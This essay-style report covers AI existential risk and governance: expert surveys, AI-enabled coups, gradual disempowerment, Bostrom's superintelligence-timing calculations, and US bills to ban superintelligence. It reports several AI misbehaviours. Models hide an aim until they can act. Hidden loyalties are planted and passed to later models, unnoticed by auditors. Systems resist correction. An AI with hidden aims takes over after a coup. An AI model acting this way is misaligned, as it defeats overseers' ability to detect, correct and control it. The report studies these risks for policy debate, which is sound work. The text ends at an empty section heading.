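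Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them about AI. The team concluded that existential risk was not the dominant concern that headlines suggest. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results because the two surveys asked different questions. A researcher can think extinction has a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which she can already see.

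The estimates are much better evidence of expert opinion than of the risk itself. AI researchers have no experience of superintelligence, and good forecasters earned their reputations on questions settled within a few years. The superforecasters' lower figure may reflect better judgement or too much trust in historical patterns. After months of debate, the two groups in the tournament still disagreed almost as much as before.

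### Why this harm is different from unemployment

Even if unemployment were very high, a government could pay benefits, tax the owners of machines or create public jobs, and it could try another policy if one failed. People who lost control of an AI system might not get a second attempt, because the system would have a reason to resist correction and because extinction, if it followed, would be permanent. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

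An AI system could also escape human control inside one AI company while employment everywhere else was normal, so payroll data would give no warning. Machines that obeyed every instruction could still take every job, and an alignment technique that worked perfectly would not raise anyone's wages if that happened. Loss of control and job loss are more closely linked if people lose influence gradually as machines take over the economy.

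Economists who study automation can draw on two centuries of mechanisation, but there is no record of people losing control to machines more capable than themselves, and human extinction would leave nobody to record it. Researchers must rely on analogies with apes and evolution, experiments with weaker systems, and near misses such as the Hugging Face attack. More near misses would help them judge how often training goes wrong, but would reveal less about whether a superintelligence could prevail over people, because people by definition keep or regain control in a near miss.

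## Who would hold power, and who would gain?

If researchers solved alignment and superintelligent machines did exactly what their owners wanted, a great deal would depend on who owned them, because the machines would obey a tyrant just as they would obey a parliament.

### Ruling without soldiers or officials

Even a dictator needs soldiers to put down revolts, officials to collect taxes and workers to keep the electricity running, and any of them can refuse. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations turned much of the public against Nixon, who left office within a year.

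Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects would be best placed to misuse them.

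A head of state could insist that the machines obey him. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that buys robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival power is arming. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first if the two conflict. In some situations the robots will then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

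The head of an AI company would be more likely to work in secret. Researchers have already built simple models that hide an aim until they can act on it. A chief executive who used AI systems as research staff could tell them to give the next generation of models a hidden loyalty to himself. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, until some models that had it controlled weapons. Outside auditors might miss it if their own AI was weaker than the company's, or if the company withheld its training data. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing, because it would take a lot of technical work. That work becomes easier as companies automate their research.

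A small group could also gain power by controlling far more AI labour than anyone else. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the largest AI company will have computing power for about $10^{23}$ operations a second by 2030. They estimate that the human brain performs between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion AI copies. Each could work 8,760 hours a year, almost five times as many as an American employee, so the copies would equal between 5 million and 50 billion workers. About 20 million people worldwide work in research and development, so the copies would equal a quarter of that workforce at the low end and 2,500 times that workforce at the high end. The range is too wide to support a prediction, but even the low figure would be an extraordinary number of workers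 for one person to control.

Davidson and colleagues do not say how many leaders would want to seize power. Their argument requires AI far more capable than today's. The first two routes also require institutions to hand weapons and administration over to AI, and armies may be slow to do so. But the argument does not assume that AI would have strange motives. People have attempted hundreds of coups since 1950, and some succeeded with only a few battalions.

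A human coup carried out with AI could also lead to humans losing control of the AI. A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong discussion of the report, points out that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it to carry out the coup, and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had hidden aims of its own, the coup would have made it easier for the AI to take over.

### Rivalry between states

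Davidson and colleagues want armies to buy AI from several suppliers, and AI companies to share their best models with independent bodies. International rivalry makes both harder. A government that fears a rival will reach superintelligence first has reasons to gather its researchers in one secret project and to put AI into weapons early. Rivalry also makes a coup more dangerous, because whoever controlled the leading state might come to dominate the others through new weapons or much faster economic growth.

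*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that the other states would not wait for this to happen. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who later joined Meta. They argue that if one state raced towards superintelligence, its rivals could sabotage the attempt, beginning with covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as bombing data centres. Since each major power could do this to the others, none could expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. To make it more stable, they want states to be clear about what would provoke an attack and to build data centres far from cities.

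Analysts at the RAND Corporation, among others, have questioned the nuclear comparison. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation for an attack that everybody can see. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a government must judge from outside when ordinary research has become a bid for dominance. Satellites can photograph a new data centre but not a better algorithm, so they could miss a software intelligence explosion. A government might strike too late, or attack a harmless project. The victim could restore its model from a copy and move its computers underground, so sabotage may only delay its work. A missile that hit a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war.

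The idea is more convincing as a description than as a plan. Governments that feel threatened will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and they would probably be safer with some agreed limits than with none.

### Why institutions serve people

A coup has a date and a culprit. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power without either.

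Kulveit and colleagues think economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But they think it matters more that these institutions can't work without people. Firms supply coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because firms need their labour. A state that wants tax revenue and a reliable army has to keep its population reasonably healthy, educated and willing. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

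AI could weaken the dependence even if every system did what its user asked. A firm whose managers check each decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide immediately. Firms can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train, and the employer must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules. Young people who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to study for it, which leaves employers more dependent on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressures in all three institutions.

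| Institution | Why it needs people now | If people lose influence but live well | If people lose even their security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | they do the work and spend the wages | they grow richer but direct a shrinking share of production | they cannot afford land, energy or food |
| Culture | they create ideas, spread them and live by them | human art flourishes in a niche | ideas that harm people spread among machines |
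| State | they pay taxes, fight, administer and obey | elections continue but decide little | the state treats them as a nuisance or a threat |

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome "relative" disempowerment and the worse one "absolute". Relative disempowerment could look like an economic boom. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation, the economy grows by 18 per cent a year. If people received all income at first, but their income from shares, pensions and public payments then grew by only 3 per cent a year, after twenty years they would be 80 per cent richer but receive less than 7 per cent of all income. Most production would then serve other buyers, such as AI-run firms that order chips and power stations from one another. Absolute disempowerment begins when those firms outbid people for things people need to live.

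The argument about culture treats ideas as spreading by being copied, much as genes do. In the past, an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If machines can write, spread and act on ideas, a harmful idea no longer needs human followers to survive. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and fairly harmless example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

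For the state, the closest precedent is a country funded by oil revenue, which political scientists call a "rentier state". Its government needs little tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. It might not need a loyal army either, if machines did the policing and could predict protests.

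### From losing jobs to losing control

This argument connects the debates about automation and control. It starts, as labour economics does, with machines taking over human tasks and labour's share of income falling, and ends with people unable to steer their society, although no machine has rebelled. This could happen even if an economist found that incomes were rising and an alignment researcher found that every system followed its instructions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the argument into a flowchart that leads from widespread use of AI, through the loss of paid work, to people being unable to afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

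The obvious protection is for the state to tax the machines and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would solve the economic problem by making people depend on the state just when it needs them less. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has to keep their cooperation, but if the revenue came from machines, citizens would have to keep the government's favour to protect their payments. Companies that profit from automation could also spend some of the money on lobbying, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

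Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They also suggest giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping people from losing influence.

### Would people let it happen?

The comparison with oil states is weaker than it looks. Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests that good institutions that arose because the state depended on its citizens can survive when it depends on them somewhat less. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and run the oil rigs. Full automation would remove that need too, which would be a much harder test for its institutions.

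Pensioners are another apparent counterexample. They produce little, yet rich democracies treat them well, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that workers sympathize with pensioners because they expect to grow old themselves, and that soldiers and officials have parents. Machines would have no such reason for sympathy unless somebody gave them one.

People might also keep their influence by owning the machines. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a very strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many of the aristocrats' descendants stayed rich, and most people would probably accept that kind of disempowerment if the alternative was poverty.

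If AI is well aligned, people could also ask it whether they are losing control and what to do about it. Its advice would help with ignorance but would not remove the pressure to compete. An honest AI adviser might tell every firm in an industry that automation is bad for humanity, and also correctly tell each one that it will go bankrupt if it alone holds back. Good advice might make a binding agreement easier to reach, but people would still have to want an agreement.

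*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions whether AI would keep improving while people gradually lost their place in society. Data centres depend on reliable electricity, long supply chains and investors who expect customers. Mass unemployment could disrupt all of these, and frightened voters could stop the process while they still could. This objection is strong against absolute disempowerment, which people would easily notice, but weaker against relative disempowerment, because people whose incomes are rising have little reason to revolt.

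### Faster medicine

People might accept considerable danger for the benefits superintelligence could bring. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He expects it to prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and perhaps double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

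Experiments would still take time, but he argues that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology. He thinks a very large number of brilliant machines could make such discoveries perhaps ten times as often. Trials might also become shorter, because a drug that works very well shows its effect sooner. These are informed guesses by a former biophysicist who runs an AI company, and no machine has yet sped up medicine on anything like this scale.

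Amodei is less sure that the benefits would reach everybody, and the history of HIV treatment supports his doubts. From 1996, combinations of drugs made HIV manageable in rich countries, but most Africans who needed the drugs went without them for at least another decade. The drugs worked, but prices, patents and a lack of clinics kept people from getting them. A group that held power without needing anyone's cooperation would be under even less pressure to share a cure for ageing.

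### Surgery or Russian roulette?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk would be worth taking for the medicine superintelligence might make possible. Some critics compare developing superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to dangerous surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

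He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old is now, the yearly chance of dying would stay at about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let $x$ be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching then increases life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad\text{so}\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 0.97$$

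By this measure, launching at once is better than never launching if the risk is below 97 per cent. If the new medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The real choice also includes waiting while researchers make the technology safer. The table shows some of the waiting times Bostrom calculates, which depend on the initial risk and on how much of the remaining risk safety research removes each year.

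| Share of risk removed each year | 5% risk at start | 20% risk at start | 50% risk at start | 80% risk at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits in the table come with slow or moderate progress. If research is very fast, the risk soon falls far enough, and if it is very slow, waiting usually achieves too little. The formula behind the table gives the level of risk at which to launch as

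$$p = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

Here $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 per cent), $m_1$ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and $r$ is the speed at which the risk falls. If research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, $r$ is about 0.105, and the launch that is optimal under the model has an 18.6 per cent chance ($p$) of killing everyone.

That result depends heavily on the 2.5 per cent death rate. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. His model uses the higher rate because it treats people as equally likely to die in every year of their lives, although most of the deaths will come decades from now, when today's young people are old. Using 0.75 per cent lowers the acceptable risk to about 6 per cent. That figure would rise somewhat during a long delay, as the present population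 aged, but someone who started with a 20 per cent risk would still wait for years instead of eight months.

In one of Bostrom's more complicated versions, people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before. The recommendation for a 50 per cent risk and 1 per cent yearly progress then changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. In another, safety research speeds up once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can study that system directly. The best policy is then often to develop AGI quickly and pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by moving research into military projects, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

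### Whose lives count?

Bostrom's calculation counts only the interests of people who are alive now. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch of superintelligence because they may not survive a delay. The poor also have less to lose and more to gain. A healthy 20-year-old can wait a year at almost no risk, because her chance of dying this year is already about as low as Bostrom expects everyone's to be after a successful launch.

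Counting future people would change the answer completely. Suppose that a year's delay lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, that would save 82 million of today's 8.2 billion people, not much more than the 62 million who would die during the year. If survival would allow another thousand generations of the same size, the delay would save 82 billion lives on average. Bostrom made much the same point in 2003, when he argued that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. *Superintelligence 27*, from the reading group on his 2014 book, notes that the book already said that concern for existing people favours speed. He has mostly changed which question he asks, rather than his views, and he says that existing people's interests are not the only ones that matter.

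Several commenters on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reject this way of dividing up the problem. One says the calculation leaves out things ordinary people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replies that people also love their parents, who would benefit from speed, and that the two concerns may roughly cancel out. Another commenter objects that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. A third defends Bostrom, arguing that most people show little concern for the distant future when they spend, vote and have children. That may be how people behave, but it does not show that they would be right to ignore their descendants.

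An average can also obscure who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can stand for the share of humanity expected to die. A launch that killed 97 per cent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would call that an improvement. Bostrom considers fairness later in the paper, but mainly to give extra weight to people who are badly off now.

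The calculation also assumes that everyone who survives gets the medicine. If only a tenth of people got it and the others lived as long as before, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 to 77 per cent. The other nine tenths would gain no years, so for them any risk would be too high. An argument for launching quickly to help the old and the poor therefore depends on who would control the results.

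Estimates of acceptable risk vary widely. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who wanted to survive should be willing to accept more. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and says he might die in an AI catastrophe before he turns 65.

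### Purpose without necessary work

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) assumes a good outcome in which machines do the work, everyone shares in the wealth and nobody has seized power. He asks what people would then have left to do.

Losing one occupation is a different problem from losing the need for human work altogether. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the only large factory had closed. The unemployed had far more free time, but they borrowed fewer library books and gave up many of their clubs. Besides their wages, they had lost a timetable, daily company and the sense that others relied on them. A new factory could have restored all of these, because people still needed cloth and making it still required workers. In Bostrom's utopia, a public payment can replace the wages, but a new factory can't restore the rest because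 it won't require workers.

He distinguishes two degrees of this. In "shallow redundancy" people no longer need jobs, but they still have reasons to exercise, study, cook and bring up their children. In "deep redundancy" those reasons weaken too. A pill keeps people fit without exercise, a device gives them knowledge without study, and a robot may be better at comforting a child than her father is. People could still do these things, but their effort would no longer be necessary for the result. Retired people, whom optimists often mention, have experienced only the shallow kind.

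Amodei thinks this worry is exaggerated, since most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. Chess is evidence for his view, since millions of people play it even though a phone can beat the world champion. A player wants to win by her own thinking, and a machine can't do that for her. Bostrom likewise suggests that people could set themselves goals that count only if they reach them by their own efforts. Other purposes depend on personal ties, as when a friend wants you, and nobody else, to give the speech at her wedding.

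Such purposes might not satisfy people who had nothing else. A doctor who enjoys chess would probably feel a greater loss if nobody needed her as a doctor than if nobody wanted to play. But much necessary work today is dull, and many people do it only for the money. They might be glad to stop if they kept the income.

Some work might remain necessary even in a rich, automated society. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions stop serving people who no longer take part in them, citizens would still have to sit on juries, stand for office and check what the machines were doing.

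## How do proposals to govern superintelligence differ from rules for AI at work?

Rules for AI at work mostly regulate how employers use a system, while proposals on superintelligence would regulate which systems anyone may build. A recruiter can therefore break an employment rule by using a fairly simple program, while a laboratory could break a ban on superintelligence just by building a model, even if no customer ever uses it.

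### Hiring and firing

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed law on AI at work. It classes a system as "high-risk" if its maker intends it for certain sensitive uses, such as monitoring performance, assigning tasks based on a worker's behaviour or personality, or choosing whom to interview, promote or dismiss. The system's capability hardly matters, so a modest statistical model that ranks CVs is high-risk, while a far more powerful one that writes film scripts is not.

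Before selling software that ranks job applicants, a company must look for foreseeable risks, such as bias against older applicants, and check that the training data are suitable. It must also document how the software works and design it so that a person can understand and override its results. An employer that uses the software must put a competent person in charge of overseeing it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it on them. Rejected applicants can usually ask what part the software played. A breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

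These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Because of the delay, some job applicants will be rejected by faulty software without learning why. But they can still apply elsewhere or sue under existing discrimination law, and legislators can tighten the Act if it proves too weak.

California legislators passed a "No Robo Bosses Act" in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling its restrictions too broad. In 2026 the state limited firing decisions made by AI alone. Under this kind of limit, employers can still use AI to help choose whom to dismiss, but a person must take part, so the limit's value depends on how much that person does. A manager who has to review 400 recommended dismissals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them.

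The European and Californian rules both assume that a person can judge the machine's work. That is reasonable for software that scores call-centre staff, since their manager can listen to the calls. If a superintelligence recommended dismissing an engineer for reasons nobody in the firm could follow, the manager could still refuse, but she would have no good grounds for either choice. The EU's Act warns overseers about "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If the machine were better than its overseer, it would be hard to tell this bias from justified reliance.

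### Layoff notices and retraining

American employers with at least 100 workers must already give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed that large companies also report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. The companies would also report how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of AI. This last figure might be the most useful, since the Stanford payroll data suggest that employers are hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

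The reports would depend on each company's judgment of what had caused a layoff. New York added a box for automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and in the first months no company ticked it. AI may have caused none of those layoffs, or companies may not have wanted to admit that it had. A firm that loses a contract, buys AI software and cuts its staff in the same year may not know which change caused the cuts. The reports would be a useful addition to payroll records, but they would be a poor measure of how many jobs were lost to AI.

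Retraining has a better record than its critics often admit. The economist Benjamin Hyman studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme that paid to retrain people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Some officials approved applications more readily than others, which let him compare similar workers who did and did not get help. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although by the end of that period they were no longer earning more per year.

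Retraining programmes need occupations to train people for. When AI takes over only some tasks, a bookkeeper can retrain for another job, where pay may even have risen. If machines could do every job better and more cheaply, retraining would only move her from one job with falling wages to another.

### A prohibition with two conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

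The second condition matters because the statement's signatories are concerned about economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity, as well as extinction. Proof that a superintelligence would obey every instruction might satisfy the first condition, but people who expected to lose their work or influence could still refuse.

The statement does not specify how to measure either condition. Researchers were far from a consensus on safety in 2023, when many of those AI Impacts surveyed saw a substantial chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

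More than 100,000 people have signed the document, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. Its brevity probably helped it attract people with such different politics. A law would have to settle questions they may well disagree on, such as who decides that a system is too capable and what happens to a company that builds one anyway.

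### Counting chips

A country can protect its workers from unfair dismissal by software whatever its neighbours do, but most proposals to ban superintelligence include a treaty because a country cannot protect its people from one built abroad.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training and stop research that leads towards superintelligence, while keeping today's safe applications. Because the two governments do not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check how they are used.

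Tracking chips can work because training a large model takes so many of them. A modern AI chip can do about $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second, and in practice a training run might use 40 per cent of that capacity. Suppose the treaty forbade training runs of more than $10^{26}$ operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips would reach the limit in 29 days, one with 10,000 chips in nine and a half months, and a site with 100 chips in 79 years. Inspectors could therefore ignore small sites and monitor a few hundred large data centres.

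The method gets weaker as software improves. If the efficiency of AI algorithms keeps tripling every year, then after four years training the same model will take 1/81 of the computing power, and the 100 chips in the basement could do it in about one year. To stay equally effective, the limit would have to fall every year, until inspectors were looking for very small collections of chips. The proposal therefore also restricts research, but research is much harder to inspect than chips, because a new algorithm fits on a memory stick and a few people can develop it at a whiteboard.

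The treaty faces political obstacles too. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and described AI as a race that the United States was winning. A leader who believes that the winner of such a race takes everything has little reason to sign a treaty that prevents anyone from winning, unless he also believes that superintelligence might kill him.

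In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, proposed restricting data centers in the United States instead of training runs. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would stop construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) shows that the bill responded to fears about both jobs and control. Its findings include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and Elon Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon". A moratorium might slow both the spread of cheap office software and the development of superintelligence, since both would run on the same chips.

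The campaign group ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence and its precursors directly, and rejects a purely domestic ban on data centres as "unilateral disarmament". Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues that American companies could build their data centres abroad or find better algorithms, and that Chinese companies would carry on regardless.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

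Sanders moved to a direct ban on September 3, when he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They published it on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause the development of "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans to the department before developing an advanced model and get its approval before releasing it. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), each company would first need a federal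 charter, and regulators could inspect its systems and buildings and talk to its staff. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution. The United States would use negotiations and export controls to prevent other countries from building superintelligence.

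Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the bill as unlikely to pass a Congress with Republican majorities. If it has not passed when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar already seems to be planning something smaller. In November he told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, would be a priority for the next Congress and might even attract Republicans.

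Several rival bills would let companies develop superintelligence under supervision. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model posed a catastrophic risk. Each has a Democratic and a Republican sponsor.

### Match, exceed or greatly exceed

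The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the launch. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the word to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their 23 September press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as a system that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

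| Definition | Compared with people, the system must... | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September 2026 | match or exceed them | a broad range of domains or tasks |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September 2026 | exceed them | most domains |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | significantly outperform all of them | essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Bostrom, 2014 | greatly exceed them | virtually all domains of interest |

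The earlier wording would ban AGI, because a system that roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks certainly matches them across a broad range. It might even have banned GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing the same day, 3 September. Axios reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI. A prosecutor could have argued that its results in mathematics, programming and written exams already covered a "broad range" of domains.

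The later wording requires a system to exceed people, not just match them. But this is still a lower standard than Bostrom's, because the release omits "greatly" before "exceeds" and "most" could mean 51 per cent. The release also doesn't specify which people the system must exceed. GPT-6 Astra probably knows more than an average adult about most academic subjects, but it does worse than experienced researchers on long projects. A court might find that the model meets or nearly meets the definition if "human" means an average adult, but the model falls well short if it means the best specialists. The bill could remove much of this doubt by naming a comparison group, as the DeepMind scheme does by comparing systems with adults who have the relevant skill.

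A court would consider only the statute's wording, which news outlets have paraphrased loosely. Scripps News writes "most tasks", Roll Call writes "across domains", and Fortune omits the range of tasks, so a chess program would count as superintelligent under its version.

How much the bill would protect workers also depends on this difference in wording. A ban on AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks would prevent full automation, and so would protect wages more than any employment law. A ban that applied only above the human level would allow a machine that did every job as well as an average employee for a dollar an hour, which would endanger most people's wages.

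The second test in both versions covers systems capable enough to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the American government. This test does not require general intelligence, so a system that could design and release an unstoppable virus might qualify even if it could not write well. The test is close to what people fear, but it is hard to apply to a model in a laboratory because a system's power depends on its surroundings. The same model might be harmless on an isolated computer but dangerous with a bank account and access to a weapons factory.

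Hawley wrote a different definition into the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which he sponsored with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. According to CongressDocket, a website that summarises bills, the definition covers AI capable of long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. Bostrom treats autonomy as a separate matter, as do Morris and her colleagues. Because the bill's definition includes autonomy, it might not cover a system with superhuman cognitive abilities that only answered questions.

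The main trigger in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is training compute. The bill counts a system as "advanced" if training it took more than $10^{26}$ operations, and would have the Department of Energy test such systems before release. This trigger is easier to measure because a developer can calculate the number of operations before training begins, while nobody can know beforehand in how many domains a model will outperform people. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, for the same reason that a treaty limit would have to keep falling. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists one Democratic and one Republican cosponsor and a referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025.

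### Six traits that could lead to superintelligence

A regulator who waited until a superintelligence was finished might be too late to destroy it. Sanders and Casar's bill would therefore also ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and this part would have the most immediate effect.

Del Schlangen writes in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill defines a precursor characteristic as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, including for internal use. The first characteristic is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others, according to Roll Call, include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions.

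Schlangen's main objection is that, by the sponsors' own account, current models already have such traits. The sponsors claim in their press release that today's AI can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". The figures on automated research that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September support him. Schlangen also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its research. The bill covers systems that automate AI research as well as those that "greatly" accelerate it, though it is debatable whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly".

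The sponsors would probably accept most of this reading. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" other dangerous capabilities, including AI that develops new AI in place of people. He and Schlangen therefore more or less agree that the bill would outlaw what the leading companies are doing, but they disagree about whether that is a fault.

It is harder to reconcile with another of Casar's remarks, that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". A company could keep its chatbot if it removed the forbidden abilities or went back to an older model. But improving a training program takes largely the same skill as repairing an online shop's website, and nobody knows how to remove one ability and keep the other. Deception poses the same problem, because a model that can write convincing dialogue for a swindler in a novel, or play poker well, can also deceive people. Unless regulators read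 the list narrowly, it would cover nearly every capable language model.

Schlangen also objects that the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, a person is usually reckless if she knows of a serious risk and ignores it. Developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it after training, so an engineer who trained a larger model would nearly always know that it might have one of the six traits. She could be committing a crime without wanting or expecting the model to have any of them. The sponsors may intend this, on the reasoning that if a mistake could kill everyone, the law should deter people who risk that outcome as well as people who intend it. A clear list of tests, with a failing score for each, would still deter both groups and would be fairer to the engineer.

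### Is the ban worth its price?

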